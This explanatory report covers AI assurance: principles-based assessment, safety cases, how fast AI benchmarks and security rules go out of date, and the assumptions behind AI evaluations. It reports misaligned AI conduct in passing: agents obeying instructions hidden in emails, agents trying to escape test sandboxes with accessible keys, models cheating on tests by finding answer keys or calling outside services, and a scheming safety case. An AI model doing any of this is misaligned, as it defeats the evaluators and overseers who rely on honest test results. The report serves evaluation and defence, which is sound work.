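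That principle comes from *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), but it would not have exposed the fault on its own. The NCSC divides the principle into seven claims, one of which is that users must enter their credentials before they access anything. An assessor who counted only staff as users could accept all seven. The second assessor found the fault because they knew how the agent treats the text it reads.

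### Why the UK moved away from fixed product standards

The NCSC adopted principles-based assurance after decades of trouble with standardised evaluation schemes. *Assurance by Principle* (Spencer, 2023) traces the history to 1985, when the US government launched the first such scheme for computer security. In the 1990s the Common Criteria replaced it and its European equivalent, and let evaluators use different requirements for different kinds of product, such as routers and firewalls. Many countries recognised the certificates, but evaluations were slow and expensive, and people kept finding vulnerabilities in certified products.

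In 2011 Britain launched a lighter scheme, Commercial Product Assurance (CPA). Critics similarly complained that it encouraged box-ticking, and many manufacturers did not take part. The NCSC stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates on 1 October 2019, announced in 2020 that it would phase out CPA, and published its new approach in 2021.

The speed of change is one reason to rely less on fixed checklists. UKAuthority's *NCSC points to principles based assurance for technology* quotes Helen L, then head of technical assurance at the NCSC, as saying that checklists work best when people know exactly how they will use a product, "in a static environment, where threats don't change much". A fixed list can also penalise good products. NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance for Technology Assurance*, a guide for manufacturers, warns that new technology may fail compliance checks because standards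 are slow to keep up with it.

The UK's NCSC also had reasons for withdrawing from the Common Criteria scheme that had little to do with speed. In its withdrawal notice, *Common Criteria*, the agency cites weak demand and a better use for its resources. Spencer adds that buyers may prefer a certified product to a safer uncertified one because they can blame the certificate if something goes wrong. The British decision is therefore evidence that falling behind is only one of several faults in fixed standards.

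Under the new method, a manufacturer writes a set of claims about its product, based on the NCSC's principles, and gathers evidence for each. It can do the assessment itself or pay an approved test facility to do it. Duncan A, a technical director at the NCSC, explains in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* that if the evidence contradicts a claim or only partly supports it, the assessor reports a risk that the buyer will have to manage. The NCSC's certificate confirms only that the assessor followed the proper process.

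Spencer gives a fictional report based on real ones from the scheme's pilot. In it, testers could not get past a file-transfer product's security controls, but they could disable the product by flooding it with messages, and it did not check incoming files for malware. A buyer who saw only a "pass" would not learn of either weakness, but one who reads the report can add a malware scanner.

It is too early to tell whether the scheme's reports prevent more break-ins than the old certificates did, because the test facilities issued the first reports only in early 2026.

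### Claim, argument, evidence and defeaters

The NCSC borrowed its method from safety engineering. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. He found that many safety regulations were out of date and imposed "solutions" where they should have set objectives, and he recommended that companies in dangerous industries maintain safety cases. Engineers now use them in aerospace, nuclear power and car-making, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

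NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* (2024) illustrates the three basic parts of a safety case with an ordinary product. The claim is a true-or-false statement about the product, such as "The product protects itself from persistent compromise". The argument connects the claim to checkable facts, usually by splitting it into smaller claims. Here, the smaller claims are that the product detects a compromise and acts on it within two seconds, and that it stops operating when it does. The evidence is whatever supports or contradicts these smaller claims. A laboratory could attack the product repeatedly, time its response and record whether it shuts down.

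Newer versions of the method add a fourth part. Because people who build a case for safety tend to look for facts that support it, they must also look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if true. In the NCSC's example, an attacker might disable the detector first. If nobody can rule that out, the claim fails, no matter how many times the product passed the laboratory's test.

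### A short safety case about cyberattacks

Suppose a company claims that a small, cheap model gives novices no substantial help with cyberattacks. This claim would be hard to defend for the most capable models of 2026.

The claim is too vague to test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers insist on knowing what the harm is, what the system is, where it will run and how long the case is valid. A better version would be: "The model, as offered in the company's chat service, raises a novice's chance of breaking into a small organisation's network by less than five percentage points, compared with a search engine and free tools. This claim is valid until the model's next significant update."

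The argument can follow *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In that template, a developer identifies the ways an attacker might use the model, derives proxy tasks from them, decides how to run the tests and connects the results to the main claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
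|---|---|---|
| The company has considered every likely way a novice could use the model in an attack | Interviews with police and security staff who investigate amateur attackers | A novice might hand the whole attack to an agent instead of asking for advice |
| The practice network is no harder to break into than a typical small organisation's | A comparison with networks that novices have recently broken into | Real offices have old, unpatched machines that the practice network lacks |
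| Testers got at least as much out of the model as a novice could | Results from many attempts, with ready-made agent tools and published tricks for evading safeguards | Someone releases a better tool next month |
| Novices with the model did not do substantially better than novices without it | A trial that assigns people to the two groups at random | The trial was too small to detect a dangerous difference |

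The last defeater is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose each group has 50 people, and 5 break in without the model and 6 with it. The success rates are 10% and 12%, so the model seems to add only two points, which is below the limit of five. But with groups this small, chance has a large effect on the result. The standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90/50 + 0.12 × 0.88/50), or about 6.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from about −10 to +14 points. The results are therefore compatible with a model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success.

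With the same success rates, the company would need about 835 people in each group to bring the top of the interval below five points. An assessor with a checklist might correctly record that the company had run a randomised trial with a reassuring result.

When a doubt comes up, the company can answer it with more evidence, narrow the claim, admit that the claim is unproven or dismiss the doubt as unrealistic. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, covering its likelihood, how much it would damage the argument and the reasons for accepting or dismissing it. A later reviewer can check those reasons, which matters most for the third row of the table, where a doubt that was unrealistic in March may be realistic by June.

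A case like this, based on what a model cannot do, stops working once the model improves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers to start with such arguments and later have to show that a capable model would not cause unacceptable harm. The smaller claims in the case then concern people and procedures as well as the model. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the claim that a company would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. An assessor could test that claim by asking the company to hold a drill.

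### What an assessor has to understand

To think of the right doubts, an assessor has to know how the system works in five areas.

Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text, from which it may pick up dangerous knowledge, and later train it to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals can hide an ability without removing it. A customer who can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples, may be able to bring the ability back. A checklist might require the model to refuse harmful requests, but it is more useful to ask whether the model lacks the ability or has only learned to refuse, and how much extra training would undo the refusals.

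Tools and permissions can matter as much as the model. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that testers should assess a model together with all the tools and opportunities it could realistically have, including web search and the number of people who can use it. A model that only answers questions cannot delete a company's files until someone connects it to the file system. The assessor should work out the worst thing the agent could do with its present permissions if it obeyed a stranger.

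Some safeguards are behaviors the model learned in training. Others are separate filters on its inputs and outputs, or rules about who may open an account. A company may confirm on a form that it has a filter, but the filter checks only the traffic that passes through it. An assessor needs to ask the engineers who built the system which safeguards still apply when customers connect their own software directly to the model instead of using the chat service.

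The fourth area is how test scores are produced. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the UK AI Security Institute often has another language model mark the answers, using instructions from human experts, and compares a sample of the marks with the experts' own. Testers also have to tune their prompts on different tasks from those they use for the final score, or the score will be too high. Apollo warns that even small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the outcome. A score of 20% might mean that the model could not do four tasks in five, or that the practice computer kept crashing. The assessor can ask who read the failed attempts and how many were the model's fault.

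The last issue is what changes after approval. UK AISI would consider testing a model again when its developer adds a tool, trains it for a special field or lets it handle longer documents. It would also consider this when an outsider publishes a new way to run the model as an agent or get round its safeguards. In the outsider's case the developer has changed nothing, so a checklist that calls for a new assessment after each update would not trigger one. The question for assessors is what someone could build around the model today that they could not build when it was tested.

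Few people could answer all five questions alone. Apollo recommends teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger being assessed, because a good programmer who knows nothing about biological weapons may run the wrong experiment.

### Differences between assessors

Two competent assessors may look at the same evidence and disagree. Spencer expects some test facilities to gain a reputation for being more cautious than others, which would make their reports hard to compare. A manufacturer could then look for a lenient facility. In the NCSC's pilot, people also disagreed about what to test, and one developer did not know whether the assessment would include the operating system its product ran on.

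Fixed standards reduce this variation less than they seem to. Spencer found that CPA evaluators relied on informal agreements about what its detailed requirements meant, which could override the literal text. A written argument at least makes disagreement visible. If one assessor accepts the cyber case above and another rejects it, they can find the row of the table they disagree on and look for evidence that would settle it. The reviewers of the DeepMind case checked themselves in a similar way, with two people each examining one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work.

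### The need for predictable rules

A company about to spend a year on a product wants to know what it must do to get approval. "Satisfy an expert" is a poor answer, especially if the company can't sell the product until it does. Spencer concedes that principles-based assurance suits strict regulation less well because it doesn't produce a yes or a no. Britain kept CPA for smart meters, for instance, and the government confirmed in May 2024 that the scheme would pass from the NCSC to an energy industry committee (SECCo, *Transition of CPA scheme ownership to SSC*). Smart meters are the kind of product for which Helen L says checklists work, because their purpose is well understood.

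Assessors can make their work more predictable by agreeing on a plan first. In an older service for government customers, NCSC approved each evaluator's plan before testing began. UK AISI writes down its tasks, scoring methods and the kinds of conclusion it expects to draw before it receives a model. A company that sees such a plan knows what evidence the assessor will want, but not the results.

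This helps a buyer more than a regulator. The hospital can read a list of risks and decide which ones to accept, but a regulator with the power to block a model must eventually say yes or no. It still needs a fixed rule, set in advance, for how much doubt it will tolerate.

### Persuasive arguments and weak evidence

A long, well-organised safety case can impress a reader who doesn't check what supports it. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, partly because it would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The argument rested on the premise that people under a company's normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers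 found neither. They found only a short paragraph in which DeepMind said that oversight had worked on nearly everyone so far.

The reviewers also found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The update passed the company's checks without anyone trying to hide the fault. Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss is below the $1 billion threshold they had set for severe harm.

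The episode supports both sides. DeepMind's argument contained a badly supported premise, but the company had published it, so outsiders could challenge it. An assessor with a checklist might only have confirmed that the company had considered scheming. The review took six people one day a week for three months, or about four months of one person's work. A full-time team of four could do that much work in the 30 days that the US government's voluntary review allows, but the reviewers were examining a published argument and did not have to run the model.

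AI makes the problem worse, because a company can now use it to generate a polished safety case that none of its staff understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing the person who makes the decision as well as the document. That person should be able to explain the case, reason with it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. They should also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For example, an assessor could ask an executive how the test results would change if the model gained web access, then run the test. Barrett and colleagues wrote sample tests for decision-makers but have not tried them on anyone. Bloomfield also helped develop the safety-case method they build on, so their favourable view of that method is not independent.

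### Checklists as a minimum

Most supporters of expert judgement would keep some fixed requirements. The NCSC's principles come with specific requirements such as a ban on default passwords, which an assessor can check without understanding how the product works. Spencer thinks the agency uses prescriptive wording where the right solution is obvious. Spencer also points out that a product can have every recommended defence and still not achieve their goal. An assessor therefore has good reason to reject a product that lacks a required item, but needs more than a completed checklist to approve one.

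The distinction matters in Europe, where the only harmonised standard for the AI Act covers quality management. Apollo told NIST that quality management systems focus on known risks, so they might not be thorough enough for the most capable models. Apollo still wants international standards for evaluations and evaluators, because without such standards companies and governments could set their requirements too low.

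Experts also find new faults, and checklists let less skilled assessors test for them. Once a skilled assessor discovers that an agent obeys instructions hidden in emails, and somebody adds this fault to the list, a less skilled assessor can check every other agent for it. The NCSC reviews its list each year from October to December and publishes the new version in February. If an assessor reports a new kind of attack in January, just after a review has closed, it may not appear on the list for 13 months.

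## How quickly tests and security requirements go out of date

A thirteen-month delay in adding a new kind of attack to a checklist is tolerable unless AI models change greatly in the meantime. Some requirements go out of date within months and others last for years, so people who want binding rules now and people who want to wait can both cite real evidence.

### Tests that models have outgrown

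Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method, go out of date fastest. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that Armadin's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless", according to The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026). Armadin sells simulated attacks, so it has a reason to criticize cheaper tests. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, also finds that AI progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it.

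Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, shows how fast a test can go out of date even when its makers try to prevent it. Phan and colleagues' paper introducing the test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), reported a best score of 8%. The AI Index recorded a gain of 30 percentage points in one year, according to CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable could use tools, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but tools alone are unlikely to explain a rise of 66 points in 22 months.

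Test makers have responded with harder and more realistic tasks. In June 2026 Irregular, a laboratory that works with AI companies and governments, launched a benchmark in which models must run code on someone else's machine, gain extra privileges and break into a restricted network. Harder tests can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's models beat the UK AI Security Institute's toughest practice network in its first round of testing, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

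A saturated test still has some value. Solving every task in a hacking test is good evidence that a model can do those tasks, and a regulator could require safeguards on that basis. But testers can no longer tell how much more the model can do. They can keep using the test on weaker models, though perhaps not for long. The UK's AISI found that the strongest open-weight model it had tested by mid-2026 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

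### How researchers measure the speed of progress

A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, so researchers who want to follow progress over several years need a different measure. Many use the "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model is expected to succeed with a given reliability. METR times paid professionals on most of its tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

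GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

AISI uses the same method for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any one model keeps the figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate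 study of hacking tasks that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran with ten security professionals.

### Growth during a delay

If a quantity doubles every D months, it doubles L/D times during a delay of L months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). (D is a time here, not the preventable harm it stood for in the earlier example about waiting.)

The EU postponed its rules for Annex III systems by 16 months. If the doubling time D is 7 months, the quantity doubles about 2.3 times (16/7) in that period and grows about 5-fold. If D is 3 months, it doubles about 5.3 times and grows about 40-fold. Small disagreements about D therefore become large disagreements about how much the quantity grows during a delay.

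| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks since 2019 (The Decoder) | 9.8 months | 3-fold |
| AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 4-fold |
| METR, mostly software tasks, all years | 196.5 days | 6-fold |
| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 7-fold |
| AISI, hacking tasks since late 2024, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 11-fold |
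| METR, mostly software tasks since 2023 | 130.8 days | 13-fold |
| METR's tasks since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 14-fold |

METR's own two figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). All the estimates date from mid-2026 or earlier. The faster estimates cover only recent years, which is a reason to prefer them for a delay that starts now. However, they are based on fewer models.

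At AISI's February pace, the horizon would grow nearly sevenfold in the 13 months it might take for a new attack to appear on a yearly list. It would grow more than 400-fold in the 41 months that the EU's first harmonised AI standard took. The 400-fold figure is not a reliable estimate, because the trend behind it covers less than two years, and AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

### Why "capability" has no single doubling time

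The table shows that D depends on the years a researcher includes, but it also depends on the tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the margins of error overlap. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software but expects the horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. For example, a model might complete a programming task that takes a person a day but fail at an easy task of another kind that takes a person a few minutes.

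Some measures can't keep doubling. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose ninefold in 22 months to 74.2%, doubling about every seven months, but it can't double again because the maximum is 100%.

Results also depend on how testers run the model. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. On its practice networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks models would probably do better with more. The 2.5-million-token limit makes results comparable from year to year, but those results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

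Uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models, which matter most to a regulator. To place the curve, testers need tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 hours to 66, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is about how much the horizon would grow over the 16 months of the EU postponement if METR's trend since 2023 continued. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, and METR now treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

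Predicting how long a test will stay useful is just as hard. AISI put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, or 5.5 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, the test should have lasted about two years. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5, and the model solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt.

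Progress may also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed no early signs of it.

None of these figures measures danger directly, since the tasks a model has just learned to do may not help an attacker. An assessor should therefore ask for the trend in the ability that a requirement depends on. If the requirement limits hacking help, the assessor should ask for the trend in performance on hacking tasks, tested under conditions close to a real attacker's.

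### Patch deadlines

Attackers' speed most directly affects the deadline for installing a patch, an update that closes a software vulnerability. On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA revoked two earlier directives and moved the most urgent deadlines from weeks to days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack. Agencies had until 7 December to adopt the new timetable. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules compulsory by the same date.

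The directive sets each deadline with four questions:

- Is the machine reachable from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
- How much control would the attacker gain?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw, so a flaw can become urgent overnight without anyone amending the directive. CISA also relaxed the rules for minor flaws. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

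That relief matters because AI tools have helped people find far more flaws than before. The table combines figures from *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) with figures from the security company VulnCheck in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) and *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026).

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities | 48,150 in the year | 100,222 by 13 November |
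| Newly exploited flaws per 100 newly published | 1.9 in the first half | 1.4 in the first half |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days in the first half |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% in the first half |

The two totals in the first row come from different counters, but the counter used for the 2025 figure had also recorded more than 97,000 CVEs for 2026 by mid-November. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), published on 1 July, cited a revised forecast of about 66,000 for the year, which the actual count passed within months.

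A rule to fix every critical flaw within 30 days would have gone out of date because attackers got faster and the work roughly doubled. A rule that sorts flaws by risk holds up better because attackers exploit so few of them. But even if that share stays steady, the number of exploited flaws rises as the total grows. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and 1,363 by mid-November. If it counted both in the same way, the monthly rate more than doubled after June. Google's researchers also found an increase using a much narrower count, with 141 exploited flaws in eight months compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

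The three-day deadline may not last long either. Cornelißen cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that in 88% of cases where attackers used a published "proof of concept" (a working demonstration of a flaw), the attacks began within 48 hours of its publication. An agency that used its full three days could be too late. For the 23% of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication, a deadline that starts that day is too late to prevent the first attack.

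CISA's catalogue can lag as well. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. VulnCheck sells access to vulnerability data, so it benefits from the comparison, but a deadline that depends on a list can't apply to a flaw until someone adds it. Organisations are also far from meeting a three-day deadline. According to a Verizon report cited by CyberScoop, they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, and took a median of 43 days.

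### Compute thresholds and named tests

The EU AI Act's threshold for training compute, 10²⁵ operations, can become too loose and too strict at the same time. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After 16 months, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take only about 4 × 10²⁴, so the new model would fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary companies with growing budgets might cross the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier.

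Training compute also doesn't reflect capability gains after training. The models AISI tested did better on its practice networks when they could use more tokens, although their training had not changed. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a practice network that no model had solved before, and AISI warns that such jumps don't always come with a new release. The Commission can partly make up for this by designating models below the compute threshold, as Article 51 of the Act allows. The threshold is therefore most useful as a simple way to decide which models to examine first.

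A requirement that names a benchmark goes out of date sooner. If a law required extra safeguards for models that scored above a certain level, it would soon cover nearly every new model, including harmless ones, as developers caught up. Legislators can reduce the problem by having the test named in a document that a regulator can change quickly, rather than in the law itself.

### Controls that last longer

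Requirements for access limits, isolation and logging don't depend on a numerical threshold that AI progress could overtake. If an agent can read only the files it needs for its task, an attacker who takes control of it can't use it to steal other files, however clever the attack. Goldfarb (2026) argues in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals* that defence still depends mainly on several layers of protection and well-built applications, even though AI has made it faster to find and exploit flaws.

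VulnCheck's data support much of this. Of 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI, attackers had used only 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws rose sharply. Attacks on AI products also used familiar methods. Attackers got into Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, through software flaws, then stole login details, installed programs that mine cryptocurrency and tried to move to other machines. Quick patching, careful storage of login details and separation between machines are old defences, and each would have hindered these attackers.

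Garrity concludes that people have overhyped AI's effect on attacks so far, but that it is too early to know how exploitation will develop, since attackers may start using a flaw years after it is published. The later count of 1,363 exploited flaws is a reason to take that caution seriously. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). That warning is compatible with Goldfarb's view, because a defence may remain sound even after assumptions about who can carry out the attack become outdated.

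The details of general controls do go out of date. A rule that developers must isolate a model during tests still makes sense, but Slater has watched agents try to escape from their test environment onto the cloud machine that runs it, using keys they could access. An isolation method that was strong enough for last year's models may fail with this year's. Similarly, a company may keep complete logs but have a person read them only once a week, which is too slow when an agent can do damage in minutes.

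A sound procedure can also become unworkable when there are too many reports to handle. Security researchers normally report flaws privately so that developers can fix them before attackers learn of them. In October 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began taking reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public because AI-assisted researchers were sending so many.

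Rapid AI progress therefore doesn't justify delaying requirements to limit access, isolate models and keep logs, any more than it justifies delaying incident reporting. An isolation requirement from 2024 may still be right even if the evidence that a company meets it is a year out of date, so assessors can ask whether the company has tested these controls against current models.

### An audit of three AI standards

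An outdated requirement can look much like one that was weak from the start. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a line-by-line audit of three documents that organisations use as security guidance: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US agency NIST, a toolkit from the British data protection regulator, and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The researchers acknowledge that none of the three is mainly a security standard.

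Five researchers independently read each document and noted any recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. They found 136 such concerns: 28 in the American framework, 30 in the British toolkit and 78 in the EU list. They assigned each concern a cause, such as vague wording, and rated its probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. For example, they objected that the British toolkit suggests that organisations map where their data goes but does not require it. Four industry experts then checked a selection of the concerns, spending an average of about 65 minutes each. A concern passed this check if at least three experts accepted it.

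The headline results are that the American framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed and that 80% of the British toolkit's high-risk concerns remain unresolved. But the researchers' formula measures the share of a document's concerns that they rated high or extremely high, not the share left unresolved. A document whose only concern was rated high would score 100%, worse than a document with 49 such concerns out of 78. The percentages also don't match the published counts. The count for the American framework is 17 of 28, or 61%, and no whole number out of 28 gives 69.23%. The count for the British toolkit is 19 of 30, or 63%.

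The ratings depend heavily on judgement. The researchers report strong agreement, between 0.84 and 0.90 where 1 is perfect, but that measure covers only whether a problem was present, not how likely or severe it was. They settled differences in coding by discussion and list subjective scoring among the study's limitations. The audit gives assessors a useful list of passages to question, but its percentages are a poor basis for ranking the three documents.

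It also provides little evidence of how quickly the documents go out of date. The researchers worked between May 2023 and May 2024 and scored each document once. Many of their complaints, such as undefined procedures and words like "appropriate", would have applied when the documents were first published. Measuring ageing would require scoring the same text again each year against current attacks.

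The researchers recommend more specific and prescriptive controls, which would make the documents easier to enforce but would also make them go out of date sooner. CISA's directive suggests a way to limit this problem, because its four questions stay the same while the answers change for each flaw. An AI standard could likewise refer to a separate list of current attacks, although in the EU an updated list might not have the same legal weight as the version the Commission had reviewed.

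## Which assumptions an AI evaluation rests on, and how to question them

A company can test its newest model against the latest attacks and still draw the wrong conclusion, because a test result supports a conclusion only if certain assumptions are true. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and want development halted if they can't. Their list of assumptions is just as useful to an assessor who can't halt development, because any assumption on it could be false.

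### Why developers should declare their assumptions

Developers tend to treat a model that fails its proxy tasks as safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart object that this conclusion depends on assumptions that developers may never have examined. The model may have failed because the testers overlooked a more likely attack, chose an unsuitable task or wrote poor prompts. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers should keep testing even when they can't justify their assumptions, but should not cite the results as proof of safety.

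*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that success on a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failure doesn't set an upper bound. A model that breaks into a practice network can do at least that much, but if it fails, someone else may still get more out of it. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws (buffer overflows) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When researchers gave it better tools in Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

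They also distinguish misuse by people from harm that a model causes on its own initiative. To rule out misuse, testers have to find everything that a likely attacker could find. This is possible in principle if the testers have an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training. Testers lose that advantage if the company publishes the model's weights or a thief steals them, so a misuse evaluation may depend on the company's security. To rule out harm that a model initiates, testers would need to reach the limit of its ability, and nobody knows how to show that they have.

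Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions about testing an existing model and seven about forecasting the next one. The list of six below combines most of their forecasting assumptions into one, adds the assumption that the tested system is the deployed one, and covers changes in behaviour during tests separately because evidence on that has grown since 2024.

### The threat model is complete

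Testers assume they have considered every likely route to serious harm. If they miss one, their conclusion can be wrong even if every test they run is sound.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that this argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. Anthropic had also relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. When a threat model has a gap, the system may still be safe, but the company needs other evidence to show it.

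How well testers can justify this assumption depends on who might cause the harm. Testers can learn a lot about amateur criminals from the people who investigate them. Governments keep their hacking abilities secret, so testers know less about what a hostile state could do. A model may also find ways to cause harm that no human has considered.

Some gaps in an evaluation are deliberate. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it examined whether models could greatly accelerate AI research or survive on their own outside human control. METR stated that it did not assess misuse, persuasion or the model's alignment. Quoting its finding of low risk without those limits overstates what it found.

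### The proxy task tracks the real danger

A proxy task is useful for ruling out danger only if a model that fails it would also fail the dangerous task. A model that can't crack passwords, for example, might still help a criminal steal one by deceiving an employee.

The test may also be faulty. UK AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so badly that no model could have solved it, so assessors could learn nothing about a model's ability from its failure. One model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off AISI's security alarm. METR found less serious faults when it read failed attempts by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After METR removed seven faulty tasks, the model's estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models was unaffected,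 although both original estimates had probably been too low.

High scores can mislead too. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that some questions came from BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, then found the answer key and used it. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considers neither figure reliable. Assessors worried about hacking should still examine the cheating, because a model that breaks into the test software to find hidden answers has shown some hacking skill.

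Testers disagree about whether real conditions are harder than tests. METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real ability, because AI agents usually do worse in messy everyday work. In its early-2025 trial, experienced programmers gained little or no productivity from using AI, although models could already do hour-long test tasks. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model may do much better outside the test, where it can use methods that the testers never tried. METR's assumption is reasonable for long projects that one serious mistake can ruin, but much riskier for attacks that someone can easily repeat until one works.

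*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), recommends that testers record how the test environment differs from the real one and have experts on the danger help design the task. An assessor can then ask which of the recorded differences would make the real task easier.

### Elicitation was adequate

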